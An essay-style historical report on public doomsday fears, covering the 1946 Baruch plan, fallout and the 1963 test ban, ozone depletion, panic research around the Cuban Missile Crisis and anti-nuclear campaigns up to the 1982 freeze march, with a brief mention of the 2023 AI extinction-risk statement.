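# Doomsday Fears from the Cold War to AI: Which Warnings Led to Effective Action

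## The episodes and how to judge a response

People have told stories about the end of the world since the earliest written records, mostly as part of a religion. The fear that humans might cause the catastrophe themselves, by means that science can describe, is much newer. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) finds early versions of this fear in nineteenth-century fiction, but dates serious scientific attention to the years after the Second World War, when physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb began telling the public what it could do. Since then, scientists, campaigners and officials have warned about radioactive fallout, nuclear reactors, the gases that destroy the ozone layer, a fault in the world's computers and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these warnings led to action that reduced the danger, and others led to very little.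 The main episodes are as follows.

- 1945–46: The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. The next June it proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the terms.
- 1954–63: Tests of hydrogen bombs scattered radioactive dust, known as fallout, and protest against testing spread through many countries. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.
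- October 1962: The United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and many people expected a war. The two governments settled the crisis by a bargain, part of it secret.
- 1974–87: The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut the gases.
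- March 1979: A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but many residents left the area.
- Early 1980s: Relations between the superpowers worsened, both deployed new missiles, and very large crowds marched against them in Europe and America. In 1987 the two sides agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles.
- April 1986: A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe.
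- 1990s to January 2000: Programmers warned that computers which stored the year as two digits would fail when 1999 ended. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed.
- From 2023: Hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

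### Warnings, risks and effective action

A warning is a public claim, made before the harm, that a named danger needs action. *One World or None*, a collection of essays on the power of the atomic bomb by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others, was a warning in this sense. It became a bestseller in 1946, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard also wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about a possible atomic bomb, but their letter was not a warning in this sense because the public did not see it. Private advice of this kind can change policy without frightening the public.

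A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to very many people at once, up to the end of civilisation or human extinction. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk more narrowly, as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The statute would cover a nuclear war but not a reactor accident. The broader definition is more useful for a history of public fear, because much of that fear has been about reactors.

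An action is effective if it measurably lowers the danger warned of. A law, treaty or gesture that leaves the danger unchanged does not qualify. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* distinguishes a policy's output (the rules, reports and meetings it produces), outcome (changes in how the people under the rules behave) and impact (changes in the problem itself). Only impact makes an action effective by this report's definition. Nobody can directly measure the chance of a nuclear war that has not happened, so the usual substitutes are things that plausibly affect that chance or the scale of the damage, such as the number of warheads and how quickly leaders would have to decide whether to launch them.

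How we judge a response also depends on which danger the warning was about. In their introduction to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, Burr and Montford (2003) call the 1963 treaty a significant public health success because it ended the superpowers' tests in the atmosphere. They also judge that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. So the treaty was effective action against fallout, but it did much less against nuclear war, where it may have done some harm.

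In this report, "fading" means that public concern declines while the danger does not. If people stop worrying about the ozone layer because the harmful gases are disappearing, that does not count as fading. To show fading, a historian needs separate measures of concern and danger covering the same years.

### Feeling, behaviour, policy and danger

Accounts of these episodes often do not distinguish between how people felt, what they did, what governments did and whether the danger fell. Each can change without the others.

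Strong fear can leave behaviour almost unchanged. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who helped to found Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, complained that many people felt private individuals could do nothing about government policy, however bad it was. Beard and Bronson quote the complaint as part of his case for civil disobedience. Fear also differs from panic, which means flight or other unreasoning action under an immediate threat.

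Governments sometimes act with little push from the public. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* contrasts two European agreements on pollution. Scientists from Sweden and Norway raised the alarm about acid rain with their own governments, which helped to bring about an international agreement in 1979 without a public outcry. The 1972 agreement on the North Sea came after press coverage of toxic dumping and a public outcry, and scientists had a minimal role in it.

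Danger can also rise without the public knowing. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use a nuclear weapon, but another officer overruled him. The incident remained largely unknown until 2002, so polls taken in 1962 could not have measured the public's response to it.

### Three questions for each episode

The episodes are easier to compare if we ask the same three questions of each. Was the danger real? Did people act? Did their action reduce the danger?

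When a catastrophe does not happen, it is hard to know whether the danger was real. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that put the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, and add that it is probably too early to say what the odds really were. A single estimate like this deserves little weight. But the absence of a war is weak evidence that the odds were low, since the world could also have avoided a likely war by luck.

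It is just as easy to dismiss a danger too soon. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics had alleged that regulators acted against a minor or nonexistent risk. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had in fact acted and later science showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met this standard. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. A looser standard would have counted more cases as false alarms, but the strict one seems right for this purpose, because an unproven danger has not been ruled out. When there was no danger, the third question no longer applies, and the question becomes what harm or expense the action caused. The American campaign against swine flu in 1976, one of the four, led to some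 deaths.

Two fairly simple cases show how the questions work.

| Episode | Was the danger real? | Was there action? | Did the action reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of the bomb, 1946 | Yes | Proposals and talks, but no agreement | No |
| The ozone layer, from 1987 | Yes | Yes, a treaty that every country has ratified | Yes |

According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan in 1946 under which an international authority would control the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on the weapons first and measures to check compliance second, and he wanted to keep the veto. Neither side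 changed its position in the next six months. The plan went to a vote on the last day of the year, the Soviet Union abstained, and both countries went on with their bomb programmes. In policy studies terms, the negotiations produced output, namely proposals and a report, but had no impact.

The ozone treaty did have an impact. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN weather agency WMO, reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third, relative to the levels before the hole appeared. These levels are a better guide to the danger than the size of the hole in any one year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In November, the American weather agency NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring.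 The treaty was still working in 2026, but an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, had enlarged the area in which ozone breaks down. The hole would have been even larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

### What would have happened anyway

Action that follows fear may not result from it. Anyone who says that a warning worked is making two claims about what would have happened otherwise, and they need different evidence. One is that the danger would have been greater without the action. The other is that without the public fear raised by a warning, protest or accident, the action would not have come, or would have come later or in a weaker form.

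Scientists can test the claim that CFCs endangered the ozone layer. Laboratory work and measurements had established how the gases destroy ozone, so Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, could model a world in which governments had never regulated CFCs. No comparable model exists to test whether governments would have signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 if the public had been calm.

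The 1963 test ban shows how hard the political question is. The treaty followed protests against fallout and stopped most of it, but the documents that Burr and Montford collected show several other motives. President Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried about a West German bomb. The Cuban crisis had made both governments keener on an agreement. The Americans were also concerned about world opinion and pressure from allies.

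Even the form of the treaty does not show whether public fear of fallout drove the negotiators. They had wanted to ban all tests and ended up banning the ones that spread the most fallout, which fits that explanation. But problems with verification could also explain the result. Talks on a complete ban failed over inspections on Soviet territory, which the Americans thought necessary for telling underground tests from earthquakes, whereas instruments could detect explosions in the air from a distance. Protest may have been essential, or it may have strengthened leaders who already wanted a deal, and the sequence of events alone is not enough to tell which.

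A forecast made at the time can serve as a rough counterfactual. In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and Beard and Bronson count this slow spread among the signs that policy can reduce risk. The slow spread is limited evidence, because McNamara may have forecast too many. Beard and Bronson also note that by some estimates up to 56 states have been capable of starting a weapons programme, and that most either never began or gave up voluntarily. Some of those states would presumably have abstained under any policy.

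### Kinds of evidence

Opinion polls give the most direct evidence of what people felt. Their main weakness is that the pollster's question prompts and shapes the answer. Someone who tells an interviewer that nuclear war is likely may not have thought about it for weeks, and a small change in wording can change the result. Comparisons over time are most reliable where pollsters have repeated the same question.

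Records of behaviour, such as counts of evacuees, shop sales or attendance at marches, show what people did but not why. A family that drove away from a damaged reactor may have been terrified or following official advice.

Statistical comparisons can find effects that no single case reveals. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study in which two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the nuclear tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Nobody could identify the victims, because their cancers look like any others. However, the groups or periods being compared may differ in other ways too. This problem is worst for the largest question, whether fear leads governments to act, because there are only a handful of episodes to compare and they differ in many respects.

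Archives give the best evidence of why a decision was made, but they open late and incompletely, and officials do not always write down what they intend. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presents cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from Stalin's personal files. In one of them Stalin approves a proposal for permanent international inspection. That cable alone could make his government seem open to control of the bomb, but he had begun a crash programme to build his own in August 1945. The Wilson Center cautions that his close attention to the talks does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. It also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. If this one man's late recollection is correct, more public alarm in the West would probably not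 have saved the 1946 plan.

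## Fear and panic: the Cuban Missile Crisis

Officials deciding whether to tell the public about a danger often worry that the news will cause panic. The Cuban Missile Crisis offers an unusual chance to check whether it does. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy told Americans in a television address that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, that the navy would stop further weapons shipments, and that the confrontation could end in worldwide nuclear war. Seven months earlier, for unrelated reasons, researchers from Chicago had interviewed people in four small Illinois communities about their moods and worries. Before the crisis was over, they returned to two of the communities and began interviewing the same people again.

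### What counts as panic

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) identifies two main ways sociologists have used the word "panic." The older meaning is extreme and groundless fear. The other is flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon their young children to save themselves. The second meaning is more useful for judging a response to a warning because it describes behavior. Leaving a dangerous place is not necessarily panic, since it may be sensible.

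Fear and panic are hard to tell apart in practice. Quarantelli points out that flight that looks irrational to an outsider usually makes sense given what the people fleeing knew. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic*, adds that observers tend to decide afterwards that there was a panic, especially if many people died.

According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when several conditions coincide: they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. They must also have some hope of escape, since people who think they are completely trapped, for instance in a sunken submarine, tend not to panic. These conditions rarely coincide in disasters, so panic is rare. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) quotes Quarantelli as saying that he had found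 only "a very few marginal instances" in nearly 700 field studies.

Clarke describes a 1977 fire at a Kentucky nightclub that killed 165 people. Most guests filed towards the exits, and some pushed or jumped over tables once the smoke and flames reached them, but guests did not attack one another to get out. Clarke thinks more of them would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner. If so, the staff's warning was too late or too mild, and the guests' calm contributed to the deaths.

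Fear and worry are feelings, and a terrified person can still behave well. Clarke notes that survivors who describe a "mass panic" are usually reporting how frightened they were. A moral panic is different again. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term familiar in 1972 with a study of the reaction to fights between groups of young people at seaside resorts. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, describes moral panics as episodes in which part of the population demands protection from a category of people it believes to be dangerous, often because of unfounded claims. They need not involve flight, and the people who lead them may pursue their aims methodically.

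*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) proposes three ways in which panic may involve elites, the people in charge: they may fear public panic, cause a panic, or panic themselves. The fear of public panic matters most for warnings because it gives officials a reason to withhold bad news. Kennedy's government kept its discovery of the missiles secret for six days, but mainly so that it could choose a response before the Soviet government learned of the discovery, which makes the secrecy a poor example of elite panic.

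### The Illinois interviews

The National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago first interviewed people in four communities in March 1962 to test a questionnaire on happiness and anxiety. When the crisis came, it reinterviewed 547 people in the most prosperous and the poorest of the four, between 27 October and 4 November. *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz, 1963) reported the results, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reviewed them together with national polls.

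Most people knew what was happening. About 79% had heard Kennedy's address, and 80% could name Soviet missile bases as the reason for his action. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose from 28% to 65%, and 93% had thought about the world situation. Other measures changed much less, or in an unexpected direction.

| In the past week | March 1962 | October–November 1962 |
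|---|---|---|
| Thought about the atomic bomb or fallout | 28% | 65% |
| Thought about their health | 67% | 52% |
| Thought about death | 37% | 29% |
| Felt nervous or tense | 51% | 54% |
| Had headaches | 47% | 41% |
| Felt "on top of the world" | 46% | 31% |
| Described themselves as very happy (in general) | 23% | 28% |

The interviewers asked about eight physical symptoms of anxiety. Four had become more common and four less common, and the average score rose from 3.5 to 3.9 out of a possible 24. Pleasant feelings became rarer, but unpleasant ones such as loneliness and depression hardly changed. Caplovitz suggests that the crisis may have distracted people from their own troubles.

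Few people changed their behavior. Only 36% called the week different from most weeks, and fewer than a third of those gave Cuba as a reason. When asked directly, 11.5% said they had done something, or avoided doing something, because of Cuba. About 4% of the whole sample had done something for their safety or survival. One mother said that her children had come home with typewritten lists of what a family of four should store, and that she had bought some supplies for the basement. She was clearly taking the danger seriously, but it would be odd to call this panic.

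Many people were nevertheless worried. Caplovitz measured worry about Cuba by four signs, including raising the subject unprompted and being disturbed by Kennedy's proposals, and found at least two of them in 49% of the sample. One woman said that she and her colleagues tried to avoid the subject at work but always came back to it, and that she expected to be bombed. Most people did not share her expectation. Cuba or the international situation had been most on the minds of 41%, but fewer than 3% mentioned surviving a war.

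Drinking is the one habit that seems to have changed noticeably. Smith reports that 21% of those asked had drunk more often than usual and 4% less often. However, this question was asked only of people who had drunk that week. That would have left out anyone who had given up drinking for the week, so the net increase of 17 points is probably too high.

People interviewed early in the second round were less happy than those interviewed later, but Caplovitz could see from the same people's answers in March that the early group had already been less happy then. They were more often poor, old or badly educated, and interviewers had found them at home sooner. Without the March interviews, the difference would have suggested that the crisis had made people unhappy and the settlement had cheered them up. Similarly, people who were worried about Cuba had more symptoms of anxiety than the rest, but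 they had also had more in March.

### How far to trust the panel

The most serious weakness is the timing. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October, the second day of interviewing. Only 76 people answered on the first two days, and some of those may have already heard the news. Most of the questions were about the past week, so someone interviewed on 4 November was describing a week that had begun with the settlement. The figures for changes in behaviour may therefore be too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

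Worry was about ten percentage points more common among people interviewed on the first two days than among those interviewed on the last four. The early group also had slightly more symptoms than they had reported in March. These differences are in the direction one would expect if the later interviews missed some of the fear, but they are small. With so few early interviews, a moderately larger effect could have gone unnoticed.

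Caplovitz also questions the assumption that March, the baseline, had been a normal month for these people, and says that the ideal comparison would have been with September. A seasonal change in mood could have hidden an effect of the crisis or been mistaken for one. In their haste, the researchers also left out of the questionnaire a direct question about how worried people had been at the height of the crisis.

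Finally, two small Midwestern communities cannot represent the whole country. People in Washington, or in Florida, where the army was assembling troops, had more reason to be afraid. Fear may also have varied by social position. Caplovitz found that people with more education and income were more prone to worry in the first two days, and that they calmed down faster. This finding rests on a few dozen interviews, but it could help explain why the written record, mostly left by educated people in cities, shows more fear than the survey.

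### Students, shoppers and memories

Vivid accounts from universities suggest greater fear. Mark Chesler and Richard Schmuck questioned students at the University of Michigan, and Smith quotes one who felt "numb, afraid, and helpless" and another who felt that everything they were doing had become meaningless. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, said that students at Harvard were literally scared for their lives. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had helped to develop the first atomic bomb, cancelled his classes. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cuba 20 Years Later*, a few Harvard students joined a Yale group leaving for family holiday homes in northern New England.

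Student opinion varied more than these examples suggest. The Harvard Crimson's *US Students Concerned, Fearful* (1962), published two days after Kennedy's address, collected reports from student editors across the country. The editors described students as shocked and could remember no issue that had caused as much concern, but they reported a general feeling that total war was unthinkable and would not happen. Some students responded politically, and a protest meeting at Berkeley drew crowds of 800 to 1,500 for more than four hours. Törnqvist (1964), in *Kubakrisen och studenterna*, a summary of the Michigan study for Sweden's board for psychological defence, stated that political attitudes grow stronger in a crisis that directly affects one's own country.

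There were also reports of shoppers rushing to buy food. The historian Alice George gathered many such stories in *Awaiting Armageddon* (2003), along with evidence that civil defence was not ready for an attack. These reports are compatible with the survey. If 4% of adults nationwide had taken some safety measure, that would have been more than four million people, enough to empty the shelves of some shops. A reporter visiting those shops would have seen what looked like a general panic.

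Press reports of panic deserve some caution. Quarantelli describes a Swedish radio programme about a fictitious accident at a nuclear power station. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. A later survey found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and no one had fled.

Memories have a similar bias, since people remember and retell the most frightening moments. Smith quotes a man whose parents moved his bed into their room on the evening of Kennedy's speech, because it might be their last night alive. Many families no doubt felt the same fear, but these parents kept their child close, which is almost the opposite of panic as disaster sociologists define it.

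The evidence suggests that fear was common and sometimes intense, that a small minority prepared for war or left home, and that panic was rare. Smith goes further, concluding that the public "remained psychologically intact". That seems a fair description of the Illinois sample, but the interviews were too few and conducted too late to show that it was true of the whole country during the worst days of the crisis.

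It is less clear why people stayed calm. Many may have trusted Kennedy or thought war unlikely, and others may have seen nothing useful to do. According to an essay on Bunk, a website on American history, people who contacted civil defence officials learned that the few public shelters lacked the necessary supplies. The author also suggests that repeated nuclear crises had numbed the public. Panic depends on some hope of escape, so people with nowhere to go would have been unlikely to panic, however frightened they were.

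For the same reason, the calm of October 1962 is limited evidence of how people would behave in an actual attack. The bombing of cities in the Second World War is a better guide. Clarke reports that American researchers who studied German and Japanese cities afterwards found terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the firestorm in Tokyo.

### Support for the blockade, and the expectation of war

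Within hours of Kennedy's address, Gallup interviewed 553 adults who had heard it. Smith reports that 84% approved of the blockade, 4% disapproved and 12% withheld judgment. In the Illinois interviews, 87% said they had been glad about the firm action, and only 7% had thought it unnecessarily risky. Worry and approval went together for most people. A government that assumes a frightened public will turn against its policy could easily be wrong, at least in the short term.

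Americans wanted something done but did not want a war. In September, before the missiles were discovered, only 10% favoured an invasion, bombing or other belligerent action. About half thought sending troops to overthrow the Cuban leader Fidel Castro would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Of those, 19% supported an invasion, compared with 36% of people who thought such a war unlikely. Gallup's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) reports that Gallup editors at the time thought the blockade had eased the public's frustration at wanting action without war.

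The expectation of war probably peaked in the last week of October, but no national poll measured it then. Even in the Illinois sample, 45% thought the Cuban situation had made war less likely, while 28% thought it had made war more likely. By April 1963 only 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure Gallup recorded in the 1950s and 1960s. The wording may have made some difference, because in 1963 Gallup asked the one-year question only of people who already expected a war within five years. But the five-year figure was also low, at 24%, down from 53% in September 1961. Concern about nuclear war later fell further, though later events had more to do with that decline.

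### Leaders' fear and the hotline

The public's fear cannot have had much direct influence on the first and perhaps most important decision of the crisis, because Kennedy and his advisers chose a blockade over an air strike between 16 and 22 October, before the public knew about the missiles. They could still anticipate what voters would accept, and the polls suggest that voters would have accepted a cautious response.

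James Blight, a psychologist who interviewed many of the surviving officials, argued in *The Shattered Crystal Ball* (1990) that the leaders' own fear helped them avoid war. In his account, the crisis began as a contest of wills in which each side expected to control its own actions. As the days passed, Kennedy and Khrushchev came to see that an accident, a misread signal or a subordinate's decision could start a war that neither had chosen. This frightened them into slowing down, considering the other side's position and searching for a way out.

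The two men's actions on the last weekend fit the argument well. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier planned to answer such an attack with an air strike, but he held back. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey, so long as the Soviet government kept this part of the deal secret. Khrushchev accepted the settlement the next morning. Senior officials on both sides were certainly afraid. McNamara, the defence secretary, later said he had thought he might never see another Saturday night. Anatoly Gribkov, then chief of operations of the Soviet army, recalled believing that a nuclear catastrophe was close.

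Kennedy hid the concession on Turkey because he expected it to be unpopular at home and among allies. If he had been giving way to a frightened public, he could have announced it and taken the credit. Public opinion probably helped to rule out an immediate invasion, but it seems to have made the final compromise harder.

Blight's argument calls for caution for two reasons. Much of the evidence consists of what officials remembered about their feelings a quarter of a century later, when they knew that caution had worked. The fear is also hard to separate from the beliefs behind it. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured an air strike. He said afterwards that he had not worried much about the outcome because he was confident that American military superiority would make the Soviets back down. That confidence would explain both his boldness and his lack of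 fear, though he may have been bolder because he was less afraid.

Fear does not always make people cautious. Someone convinced that an attack is coming may want to strike first. Castro, who expected an American invasion within days, wrote to Khrushchev on the night of 26 October to urge a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded. The Soviet submarine commander who wanted to use a nuclear weapon may have believed that war had already begun. Fear seems to have helped in Washington and Moscow partly because the leaders still had time to think and someone to negotiate with.

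Communication between Washington and Moscow was dangerously slow. Khrushchev's long private letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and at the end of the crisis he had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement in Geneva to set up a direct link, which soon became known as the hotline. It began working on 30 August, a few weeks after they agreed to ban most nuclear tests. The link was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular films, and ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Written messages left less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call and gave leaders time to consider a reply.

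Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for a hotline between Washington and Moscow since 1960, and diplomats had discussed one in disarmament talks. The crisis added the leaders' own experience of waiting for messages while their forces were on alert. The hotline reduced the danger that had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, a war that began because they could not reach each other in time, but it removed no warheads and could not have stopped a government that wanted war. In June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war, Moscow and Washington used the line to assure each other that they did not intend to join in.

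## Fear and political pressure: three campaigns against the bomb

In October 1962 about half of the Illinois sample worried about Cuba, but few could influence what Kennedy did next. Fear has more effect on politics when people have time to organise and know what they want. It becomes political pressure when they march, vote, write letters or give money in support of a demand specific enough for officials to accept or refuse.

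Polls measure support, which is weaker than organised pressure. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's study of how the Reagan White House dealt with the antinuclear movement, cites a Newsweek poll from March 1982 in which 60% of Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, but 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. At least a few of the supporters, and probably many, first heard of the idea from the interviewer. A politician could ignore such people unless someone organised them.

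Fear can also keep people out of politics. In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) describes Diamond and Bachman's analysis of surveys of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government than others and more willing to take part in politics, while those who thought that annihilation was likely and that humanity would not survive were less interested. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a campaign that frightens people could produce either of them.

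Three campaigns against nuclear weapons turned fear into pressure, with very different results.

| | 1945–47 | 1954–63 | 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | An atomic arms race that would end in war | Fallout from tests, and nuclear war | War between the superpowers |
| Main demand | International control of atomic energy | An end to nuclear tests | A mutual halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons |
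| Who could grant it | Washington and Moscow, together | Each testing government alone, or several by treaty | Washington and Moscow, together, though Congress could refuse money |
| What changed | Civilians took over the American programme | The treaty's parties moved their tests underground | Reagan's language softened, Congress bought fewer missiles, and a treaty followed for disputed reasons |
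| What did not | Both countries built bombs | Testing and the arms race went on | Testing and production went on |

### The scientists' movement, 1945–47

Scientists who had built the bomb were the first to organise. In the autumn of 1945 they formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other wartime laboratories, and these associations soon joined together in the Federation of American Scientists. They told the public that other countries would learn to make the bomb within a few years, that there was no defence against it, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. In *One World or None*, a bestselling collection published in 1946, the physicist Philip Morrison described the destruction he had seen at Hiroshima as if it had happened in Manhattan. Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, later said that the aim had been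 to scare people into being rational.

The scientists won a dispute at home over who would run atomic research. A bill before Congress in October 1945 would have given military officers a large role. The scientists lobbied against it, and in August 1946 President Truman signed a different law that put the programme under a civilian commission. Congress could grant this demand on its own, and few people in Washington knew enough to contradict the scientists. But the law also prohibited sharing most atomic information with other countries, even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

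International control was much harder. The most careful plan came from a panel that advised Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the panel, and Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 started from the technical problem that countries that want nuclear power and countries that want bombs have to mine the same uranium and build many of the same plants. Inspectors who visited nationally owned plants would have to judge the government's intentions, which could change overnight.

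The panel proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the plants that could make bomb material, leaving countries only the safer activities, such as research. Inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions, because any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great lead over the others. The panel promised other countries warning of cheating and time to respond, but did not promise to prevent it.

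Before taking the panel's plan to the United Nations, Baruch added the rule that no country could veto punishments. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the Soviet government would never accept it. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the system was working, and it tested two of them at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Soviet officials could see the plan as a way to prolong the American monopoly.

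The scientists could press only Washington, and the Soviet Union had no independent movement that could press Stalin for the same thing. Even in the United States, public concern did not clearly favour the scientists' demand. Most Americans told pollsters that their country should keep the secret of the bomb to itself. A frightened person could reasonably want either international control or a longer American lead, and the scientists had been more successful at persuading people of the danger than of their solution.

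### Fallout and the test ban, 1954–63

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini, about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons within about a year and a half.

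Nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout in peacetime, so campaigners could point to a danger that already existed. Their demand, an end to testing, was easy to understand. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, with more than 9,000 scientists' signatures from over 40 countries. New organisations, including SANE in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain, held marches and bought newspaper advertisements.

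The baby-tooth survey measured children's exposure to fallout. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive element that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk, so some of it ends up in their bones and teeth. A tooth takes up strontium mainly while it is forming, so a baby tooth records exposure around the time of the child's birth. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 320,000. The physician Louise Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed that strontium-90 had increased in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s.

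The survey measured only exposure, so it could not show that any child had been harmed. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous such small doses were. But parents no longer had to rely on government assurances about how much fallout was reaching their children.

The best evidence that this pressure affected policy comes from 1958. In August, President Eisenhower told advisers who wanted to continue testing that world opinion had become more powerful than the new weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn. Protest was only part of the reason, since the Soviet government had announced a halt in March and the Americans did not want to look like the obstacle. Eisenhower's remark is still stronger evidence than a policy change that merely followed a march, because it records the reason he gave at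 the time.

The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. On 1 November some 50,000 American women demonstrated in about 60 cities, but Kennedy had already resumed underground tests, and he resumed atmospheric tests the following April. Public opinion had helped start the pause but could not sustain it once one government decided to end its participation.

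The treaty of August 1963 made part of the pause permanent. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The parties needed no inspectors, and any of them could withdraw on three months' notice. Whatever his reasons for signing, Kennedy needed public support to get the treaty through the Senate, and at this stage he was using the movement at least as much as it was influencing him. Early letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of SANE, organised a campaign for ratification with Kennedy's encouragement. By September about four in five Americans approved of the treaty, and the Senate ratified it by 80 votes to 19.

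The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout declined. France and China did not sign the treaty and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Overall, testing hardly slowed, because it moved underground, where weapons designers could learn most of what they needed. The American military chiefs had made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support, and Kennedy promised them one. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to roughly 40,000 in 1986.

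The campaigners had asked for an end to testing to stop the fallout and slow the arms race. Governments could deal with the fallout without giving up any weapons, and that is largely what they did. The treaty also removed the evidence that had made the campaign persuasive, since parents could no longer point to rising strontium levels in their children's teeth.

### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980, Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Cortright argues in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022) that the proposal worked politically because people could understand it without technical knowledge and opponents could not easily call a mutual halt one-sided. In November 1980, Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam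 draft, and other activists put the freeze to voters in three districts of western Massachusetts, where it won 59% of the vote. Of the 33 communities there that Reagan won in the presidential election, 30 also backed the freeze.

Reagan's first year in office helped the campaign. He began a large military build-up, and he and his officials spoke publicly about fighting a limited nuclear war. In a September 1981 Gallup poll that Cortright cites, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30% thought the chances were "good" or "certain". On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people gathered in New York, where the United Nations was holding a special session on disarmament, for what was then the largest political demonstration in American history.

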